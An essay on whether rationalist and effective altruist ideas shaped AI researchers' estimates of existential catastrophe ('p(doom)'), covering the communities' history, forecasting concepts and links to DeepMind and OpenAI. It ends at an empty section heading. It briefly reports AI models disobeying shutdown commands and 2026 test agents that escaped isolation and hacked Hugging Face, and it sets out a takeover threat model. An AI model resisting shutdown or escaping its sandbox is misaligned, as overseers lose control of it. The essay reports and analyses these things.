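# How rationalist and effective altruist ideas affect AI practitioners' estimates of catastrophe

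## Who are the rationalists and effective altruists, and what do they say about AI?

Some people who research and build artificial intelligence believe it could cause human extinction, and they estimate how likely that is. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. People in two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, had been sharing such estimates for years. Some critics conclude that AI researchers got their numbers from these communities, and that a high estimate reflects a researcher's social circle more than the state of AI.

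The dispute concerns AI practitioners and existential catastrophe. Practitioners are people who research or build AI systems in companies or universities, whether or not they work on safety. Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped extinction and permanent ruin together in a 2002 paper, and the usage has lasted. By this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not.

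### The rationalists

The rationalist community is a network of people who want to reason better, mainly by treating beliefs as probabilities and watching for known errors in human judgment. It grew up around blogs, including the one where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published a long series of essays on probability and cognitive bias between 2006 and 2009, known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong, which became the community's main forum. In 2000 he had founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on the danger from advanced AI, so the concern predates the forum.

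Many members arrived for reasons other than AI. In LessWrong's 2023 reader census, the largest group, 28%, had found the site through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky wrote and posted free online. About 16% worked or studied in AI, and 38% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

The community's views on AI range from near-certainty of disaster to open disbelief. By 2023 or 2024 MIRI's leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote alongside Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed, thinks the scenario implausible. He argues that an AI could set off runaway self-improvement only by becoming vastly better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined. LessWrong's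 ordinary readers are also divided. The census asked whether the site's heavy turn towards AI had been good for the world, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 6.7, and a fifth of respondents chose 4 or lower. "AI content" was a common answer to both the question about the best thing on the site and the one about the worst.

### The effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA) started with charity. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child owes similar help to people dying far away. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that he could pay for some 42,000 cures by living on a student's budget throughout his academic career. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young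 launched Giving What We Can, whose members commit a substantial share of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good. Later that year the two groups needed an umbrella organisation, and 17 people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name that caught on although they had not meant it for the public.

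Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* defines the idea as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, then acting on the answer. The definition doesn't mention AI. Bostrom's work led effective altruists from concern with blindness to concern with AI. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Ord also worked there. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Oxford closed it in 2024. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom pointed out how many billions of happy lives the future could hold. Anyone who counts those lives and looks for the most good per pound will care a great deal about even a small chance of losing them all. This outlook is called longtermism.

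One couple's fortune has paid for much of what effective altruists have done about AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former finance workers set up in 2007, formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partners named their joint work Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). From around 2014 it put growing sums into reducing existential risk. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) puts the scale at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and says that for most of its history the organisation acted mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures.

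In the first EA survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of three causes labelled "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found AI risk level with global health at the top of respondents' priorities. Of roughly 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Respondents split into two camps over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most. Those who ranked AI risk highly were also more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts, though this doesn't show how readily they defer to each other.

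These figures measure how high a priority people give AI risk, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. An effective altruist can put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and still rank it first, because the stakes are so large.

The rationalist and effective altruist communities are distinct but overlap, and neither has a creed or a membership test. Rationalists share an interest in how to think, and their centre is the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do good, took shape in Oxford. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists, 35% answered "sorta" and 37% said no.

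### The argument for catastrophe

The case that AI could cause an existential catastrophe exists in many versions. Most of them share four steps.

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything that gives people power over their surroundings, such as science, engineering, planning and persuasion. These systems may then help to design their successors, which would speed things up.
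2. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. Developers train a system by reinforcing behaviour they like, and it can learn to behave well under training conditions while pursuing something a little different.
3. A slightly wrong goal is dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. An agent built to prove theorems and an agent built to sell shoes will both do better if nobody switches them off, if nobody rewrites their goals, and if they control more money and more computers.
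4. A system that is more capable than its operators, and that has reason to resist correction, may resist successfully. People then lose control of their future for good, and may die out because the system has other uses for what they need to live.

The worry is older than either community. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would be able to sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that designs better machines, which in turn design better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Yudkowsky later added a call to action and built an institute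 around it. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom named this idea "instrumental convergence" and set out the whole case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drew many effective altruists into AI safety.

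Rationalists and effective altruists did most of the work of turning the fear of AI catastrophe into a detailed argument, though they did not invent the fear. Many AI experts have never encountered that argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like it. This could be because the argument is good and persuades those who hear it, or equally because worried people teach each other its vocabulary. Critics have more trouble explaining why 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. "Catastrophic" is broader than "existential", but most of these experts had become concerned to some degree without knowing the communities' best-known concept.

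Critics have disputed every step of the argument. In May 2023 some researchers dismissed the subject as science fiction because they felt sure that AI of human-level generality was a long way off, an objection that is less convincing now. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that a machine will not want to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. Proponents reply that the thesis requires only that the machine have a goal it cannot reach while switched off. Anthropic researchers gave them some support in June 2025, reporting that models would in some circumstances disobey direct commands in order to avoid being shut down. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found unexpected ways to communicate, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI realised what had happened only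 afterwards. This fell far short of humanity losing control of its future, but it means that someone who raised their estimate in 2026 may have been responding to events rather than to their friends.

### Probabilities, priors and updating

An estimate such as a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident a particular person is. It can't be a measured frequency, because nobody can observe many civilisations building advanced AI and count how many survive. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The shorthand for such an estimate is p(doom).

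A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. Updating means changing that probability in light of the evidence, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for doing so. Suppose two invented people, Ana and Ben, have priors for an AI catastrophe of 10% and 1%. Both then learn that an AI system being tested switched off the software that was monitoring it. They agree that the chance of seeing this is 60% if the world is heading for catastrophe and 30% if it isn't.

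Ana assigns 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 to "catastrophe ahead, and this test result", and 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 to "no catastrophe, and this test result". Now that she has seen the result, only those two possibilities remain, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.06 / 0.33, or about 18%. The same calculation raises Ben's estimate from 1% to about 2%. They interpreted the same evidence the same way, but Ana's estimate is about nine times Ben's. Ben would need between four and five independent reports of that strength to reach Ana's 18%.

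Priors strongly affect people's estimates when evidence is thin or ambiguous. A person may build a prior from historical analogies or from a chain of argument like the one for AI catastrophe, where small differences in the probability of each step also compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, gets a 41% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 6%. Neither figure covers other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons. People may also absorb priors from those they admire.

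### The charge of shared priors

Critics charge that high estimates of AI catastrophe are correlated because the people who give them share priors, not because each of them judged the matter independently. In a harsh version, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as parts of a single ideological bundle. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a milder academic version, drawing on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) of the AI safety community, especially the part with roots in effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They traced its influence to close-knit networks and shared jargon, noted how heavily members rely on trust and reputation, and warned of a possible intellectual monoculture. Fieldwork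 like this can establish that the conditions for copying exist, but not how much copying changed anyone's estimate.

Some of the doubt comes from people close to the communities. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, explained his unease with estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He blamed the community's habits of reasoning, long chains of inference built on imperfect concepts, and selection effects in which arguments people discover and pass on. Selection effects would arise even among careful and honest people. If a hundred people spend a decade looking for ways AI could kill everyone, and three spend a weekend looking for reasons it wouldn't, a newcomer who reads everything will find mostly arguments for doom. Sempere still considers the risk important, but he objects to treating doom as almost certain.

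The charge contains three claims:

1. The communities' ideas spread into the AI companies.
2. People adopted their numbers from each other.
3. The numbers therefore carry little weight as evidence about AI.

The spread of ideas, the copying of estimates and the gathering of like-minded people in the same workplaces are easy to mistake for one another. A company could employ hundreds of people who read *Superintelligence* as students and then each thought hard about whether Bostrom was right, in which case the ideas would have spread without anyone copying a number. Worried people might also gather in the same few workplaces, so that their estimates match even though none of them influenced the others. People who aren't worried can copy estimates too, as when a researcher says 0.1% because everyone in the laboratory finds the topic embarrassing.

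Even if practitioners copied their estimates from one another, those estimates could still deserve weight. Suppose a junior researcher adopts a 15% estimate of catastrophe from a colleague who has spent ten years on the problem. An outsider should not count the two estimates as separate judgments, but the colleague's reasons may still be good. To show that the estimates deserve little weight, a critic also has to show that the original reasons are poor or that hardly anyone checked them independently.

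## What does p(doom) measure, and how did stating it become a habit?

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" came from a sceptic. In a LessWrong comment of 25 May 2009, a programmer named Tim Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated it. He meant the end of the world from any cause, not from AI in particular, and he suspected that frightening numbers were good marketing. He later applied the same suspicion to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that organisations that warn of doom form around the people with the highest estimates, and that they have an incentive to promote high estimates because donors give more when doom looks likelier. Other readers accepted his point about who forms these organisations but found the one about money weaker, since the institute ran on a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Much of the criticism about shared priors is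 therefore as old as the term, and it began on LessWrong itself.

The term then mostly disappeared. A LessWrong reader who searched for it found no use between 2010 and late 2021, when Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used it in a written debate with people at MIRI. By then "doom" meant doom from AI, and people who argued about the subject often used p(doom) as shorthand and as a grim joke.

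P(doom) reached the wider public in 2023. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, GPT-4 followed in March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, began to warn the public about AI. In December Kevin Roose wrote about p(doom) in the *New York Times* as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. A day later Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained that a high number makes you a "doomer", someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly, so many people learned the term and the label together. In March 2024 Andrew Marantz described in the *New Yorker* the Bay Area dinner parties of Katja Grace, an AI researcher, where guests might open a conversation by asking for someone's p(doom). In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, for his p(doom) and gave his own as about 10%. Liron Shapira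 has built a podcast, *Doom Debates*, around the question.

### Putting numbers on beliefs

Rationalists and effective altruists already put numbers on much of what they believed, and they had decent reasons to. Words like "likely" and "a real possibility" mean different things to different people. When Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, asked 23 NATO officers what probability they thought various phrases like these expressed, their answers varied widely.

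A number also lets other people check a person's forecasts against events. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely go on to happen. Scoring rules grade each forecast individually. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Bets also test a forecast, because someone who sincerely gives an event a 20% chance should accept any bet on it that pays better than four to one.

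Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pools many people's estimates and updates the result as they change their minds. On 11 December 2021 it posted a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The pooled forecast was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera both ran articles predicting that Russia would hold off. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but questions like this settle within months, so forecasters can build a track record by answering enough of them.

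Neither betting nor scoring forecasts can test an estimate of extinction risk. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a LessWrong essay, points out that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end, so the bet is worth nothing whatever people believe. A forecaster who always answers 0% will have the best score in every future where anyone is left to score forecasts.

The essay proposes a different definition. A genie offers you a choice between letting the world carry on as it is and spinning a wheel that dooms it with probability *p* and otherwise saves it. You should obviously spin at *p* = 0 and refuse at *p* = 1, and your p(doom) is the value of *p* at which you change your mind. Yudkowsky would spin for even a small chance of saving the world, while LeCun would refuse if there were any chance of doom. This seems a sound way to give the number a meaning that doesn't depend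 on anyone ever paying out on a bet. People still have to decide what counts as doom. One commenter maintained that Elon Musk would see a permanent loss of human control, without extinction, as a good outcome.

### What the number leaves open

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the meanings people give the term: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that we die shortly after someone builds human-level AI, the same for superintelligence, and about ten others. These could have very different probabilities.

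People disagree about which event they are estimating. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both criminals turning AI into a weapon and systems escaping human control. The same article puts Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction next to a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for things going "really, really badly", which is a much broader event. A LessWrong post, *Taboo P(doom)*, gives the example of two people with the same number, one who expects machines to strip humans for their atoms and another who expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and most people live well. Some people also include nuclear war and engineered diseases. Others count only complete extinction, so they report a p(doom) of about zero even though they think AI might kill almost everybody and keep a few thousand people alive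 for study.

A p(doom) figure also depends on the period it covers. According to King, Fridman means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of King's post had the impression that most discussions concern the next ten years or less. The commenter added that someone who doubts that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas), but thinks real AGI would be hard to control, could give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Even a constant risk of 1% a year amounts to about 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five.

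Some people estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, and others estimate the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. The overall figure is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given AGI. Someone who sees a 25% chance of AGI this century and an 80% chance that it would be catastrophic gets an overall figure of 20%. So does someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI and a 25% chance that it would be catastrophic, though the two disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

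A person's p(doom) also depends on whether they assume people will act to prevent the disaster. Some give a low number because they think unrestrained AI development would be so obviously dangerous that governments are bound to step in. Someone who hears only the number is likely to conclude that they consider the danger small.

A speaker may also give either an independent impression, which is an estimate from their own reasoning alone, or an all-things-considered view, which allows for what others think and for their own likely mistakes. Hinton has given two different figures for this reason. The gap can be very large. One effective altruist multiplied his probabilities for eleven claims and got about 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. After correcting for bias and for factors that the model left out, he reported 3.38%. A year later he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*.

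The same beliefs about AI risk can yield different estimates, depending on how the uncertainty is summarized. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the world is one where the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is one where the risk is 60%. The average is 6.9%, although the risk is probably 1%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and calculated a best estimate of about 1.6%. But someone with the beliefs in this example who is asked for the probability of catastrophe should answer 6.9%, because that probability has to include the small chance of living in the dangerous world.

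### Paul Christiano's figures

People kept asking Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, for the probability of a really bad outcome. The question had many versions with different answers, so he published "My views on 'doom'" in April 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his breakdown, in which "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

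| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those AIs go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

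Christiano's figures for takeover and mass death overlap by 11 points, so adding them does not give the 46%. Most people survive in about half of the takeovers he imagines.

Two people with exactly these beliefs could give different p(doom)s: 20% if they thought the question was about mass death, and 46% if they thought it was about humanity's long-term future. Someone who thought it was about what happens if nobody tries to prevent doom would give another answer. In the comments, Christiano said that his 15% for a takeover by systems humans build would rise to around 50% if people made no effort to avoid one, and that an eventual takeover would be perhaps 80% to 90% likely if they never made any effort. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, and it is hard to picture, since companies have commercial reasons to want AI that does what they ask.

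Confusion over what counts as doom can hide agreement as well as disagreement. A commenter on King's post described two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, who both think that humanity will very probably lose power to AI and that AI will probably not kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

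The ratio between a person's figures can be more informative than the headline figure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so most of the doom he expects is extinction by 2050. Christiano's 20% and 46% imply that most people die within a decade in at most 43% of his bad futures. His overall estimate is nearly four times Buterin's, but he expects a smaller share of the bad outcomes to be deadly.

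Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. Six days after the post, the *Independent* ran a headline in which a "ChatGPT creator" put the chance of "doom" at 50%.

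### Should people stop using it?

King thinks so, both because of the ambiguity and because he thinks the number persuades nobody. Explicit probabilities sound odd to most people, and attaching one to a claim that already sounds odd makes it easier to dismiss both. He notes that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change kept most of their probability estimates in academic papers and described the danger to the public in ordinary words. He would do the same, and would name the exact event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability.

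Defenders of p(doom) answer the charge of ambiguity by saying that speakers can define the term in a clause and that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer. Shapira also defends the number, though he concedes that debating 30% against 70% would waste time. By his count, more than a third of his guests either give estimates outside the range from 10% to 90% or won't accept the question, and he finds that their views on policy tend to follow from that. A debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer to him once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. On this account, the number is useful mainly for showing whether a speaker's estimate is high or low, which is what a listener needs to know first.

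A bottom-line estimate also combines the speaker's prior with what the speaker has learned. Ana's 18% and Ben's 2% look like a deep disagreement about AI, but only their priors differed, as we would find by asking how far each of them had moved and why. This seems to me the better objection, though stating numbers also makes that movement visible. Someone who was "quite worried" both last year and now may have changed their mind a great deal without the words showing it.

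Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasting as an academic exercise but object to governments acting on the results. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligence to justify one in the same way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen strike the Earth, because small impacts are common and the relation between size and frequency is regular. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of estimates from the AI experts alone ranged from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100.

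Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge very unlikely events. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster overestimates a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand, yet the two differ on only a hundredth of all questions, and by less than one percentage point on those. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, you would need roughly a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, which Metaculus has used, and a trillion under the Brier rule. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure which of several tiny probabilities is right does best to report one of the higher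 ones.

The calculation is a strong reason not to trust anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It is a much weaker reason to distrust the 10% and 25% that some practitioners give, because a forecaster who habitually said 25% when the true probability was 1% would soon have terrible scores. To dispute those figures, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other point, that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting superintelligence. In 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in, they also wrote that there was hardly any evidence that could move an estimate either way.

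Critics complained that Narayanan and Kapoor listed many reasons why estimates might be too high and left out the reasons why they might be too low. The two did this deliberately, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. Governments also cannot avoid forecasting by refusing to use numbers. The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but it also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is a forecast.

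Numbers can mislead officials, but they also make clear how much risk a person has in mind. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the threshold for techno-optimism about a thousand times lower. Had Khan said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that she thought catastrophe was that likely.

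King suspects that p(doom) has become a shibboleth, and half remembered a joke that anyone whose number was too low could now lose access to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". Narayanan and Kapoor think that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. These are observers' impressions, and King labelled his whole post "complete speculation". Other people value the question because it draws out candid answers. Many safety researchers are cheerful and rarely mention how bad they think things are. If asked how high the risk is, they will say "high", as a climate scientist might about the climate. When asked for a number, some say they expect that AI will probably kill them and their children.

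### How the habit could make estimates alike

Once people routinely state their numbers, others hear those numbers before forming their own estimates. The likely result is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just come across pulls their estimate towards it, even if it is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among those who had seen 10, and 45% among those who had seen 65. Rationalists knew about such errors early. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote about them in *Cognitive biases*, for a book on global catastrophes, three years before Tyler's comment.

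No published experiment seems to have tested anchoring on practitioners' p(doom). An experimenter could easily do so by randomly showing half of a group of AI researchers a colleague's estimate of 1% and the other half an estimate of 50%, then comparing the estimates they give. Until somebody does this, the case that anchoring affects p(doom) rests on a well-established general effect and some suggestive episodes.

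A commenter on Christiano's post worked out a 24% chance of an AI takeover and a 15% to 20% chance of everyone dying, against Christiano's 22% and 20%. The commenter noticed the resemblance and attributed it mostly to how little information such numbers carry. Having just read Christiano's estimates would explain it equally well.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another way that estimates might converge without anyone learning anything about AI. The organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, since nobody could wait until 2100 for the answer. In any repeat, participants would naturally start from the published medians. This is a conjecture, and the tournament itself points the other way, because few participants changed their minds even though they were offered money for persuading others. People with settled views may be hard to anchor. Newcomers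 who have never thought about the question are probably much easier to anchor, but the tournament provided little evidence about them.

Anchors can also lower estimates. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) complained that when worried researchers publish only a cautious lower bound, readers remember it as the estimate. The commenter's example was 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. The commenter believed, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%.

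A group can develop a sense of which estimates are respectable. Shapira calls an estimate of 0.1% crazy. An EA Forum post described 10% to 20% as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles", and readers objected that this made anyone with a lower estimate sound unserious. Bates apologised for his estimate of 1.6%, calling it "a very radical claim", because the contest he was entering treated 7% and 35% as the bounds of the expected range. The respectable range also varies from place to place. People called one researcher an optimist for his estimate of about 5%. He guessed that they were comparing him with MIRI, where a median of 50% wouldn't have surprised him. He thought the same 5% put him on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute.

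A range like this could influence people without their noticing, when they work out an answer, find it embarrassing and recheck their assumptions. The man who cut his estimate from 37.5% to 3.38% did so because the first figure seemed far too high. His corrections may have been right, but someone who had spent the previous year among people whose estimates were 50% might not have looked for them. Some people in the communities have tried to counter this tendency by teaching others to build an estimate from scratch. *Will AI end everything?* (2023), a talk at an effective altruism conference, explained how to do this, and the speaker heard most often from listeners that it made them feel able to think about the question themselves rather than defer.

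## How did these ideas reach the AI companies?

Founders, investors and new recruits brought the ideas into the companies, and much of this left a record of who introduced whom, who paid, and who sat on which board. But hardly anyone wrote down how likely they thought a catastrophe was both before and after they met a rationalist, so claims that contact changed their minds rest mostly on recollection or other people's guesses.

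### DeepMind

In 2011 LessWrong published an interview with Shane Legg, part of a series in which a reader emailed experts about risks from AI. Legg had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

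The forecast Legg gave in the interview is older than LessWrong. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made it more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who belongs to neither community. Kurzweil was mostly hopeful about such machines, so his book doesn't explain Legg's fear of them, which may owe more to Yudkowsky's circle. Legg's doctoral thesis, which he finished in 2008, won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian counterpart of Yudkowsky's institute. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about superintelligence to about fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that the talk built up to a slide about the early 2020s headed "the Halloween Scenario".

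Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind get its first large investment. Legg and Hassabis met in 2009, when Legg was a researcher at University College London. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer, says they met at a lecture on AI safety. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of the biography, Legg then took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on more than 80 interviews, adds that Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Hassabis might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky, though perhaps not as soon.

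When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they accepted less money for the sake of safety. According to Metz and colleagues, they insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and in 2014 they sold to Google for $650 million. Because they gave up money, the sale is better evidence of what they believed than anything they told investors, though it doesn't show where the belief came from. Mallaby concedes that Hassabis has since slipped on the military promise, and TBPN Digest reports that Hassabis described himself to Mallaby as succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

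Legg spread the worry within DeepMind and also screened for people who could tolerate it. He often raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, and he told TIME that many people found that sort of thing "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said conversations with Legg led her to worry about her children's future. Hers is one of the few accounts in which a senior person at an AI company names the individual who made them more worried. Applicants who thought the subject absurd were presumably less likely to get the job or want it, so the interviews would have raised the share of worried staff even if Legg had persuaded nobody.

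### OpenAI

Elon Musk seems to have got the worry from Hassabis. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues write that this had not occurred to Musk, who soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. In July 2015 he quarrelled about the technology with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator. The dinner led to OpenAI, which they launched that December.

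Altman already knew the argument before the dinner. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes, and Altman recommended it to readers of his blog in early 2015. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. At the end of the second part, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, MIRI's then executive director Luke Muehlhauser, and GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy. People from both communities had therefore advised Altman on the subject before OpenAI existed, though he may well have been worried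 before he asked them.

Altman has since given Yudkowsky much of the credit. In February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI's work was likely to kill everyone, and Smoking Robot (2023), the newsletter that quotes the post, interprets it as a counter-attack. The post is therefore weak evidence, although its claim about DeepMind matches the other accounts.

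OpenAI's founders were also thinking about business rivalry. Fortune (2023) explains the company's non-profit form as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind and to the fear that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. The founders had accepted the claim that AI might destroy humanity, but their response to it horrified some of the leading rationalists who had developed it. Within a week of the launch, Scott Alexander, one of the rationalist community's most widely read writers, attacked OpenAI's promise to spread AI as broadly as possible. His *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) imagines well-meaning elites who prevent any one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building a bomb.

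### Grants, investments and board seats

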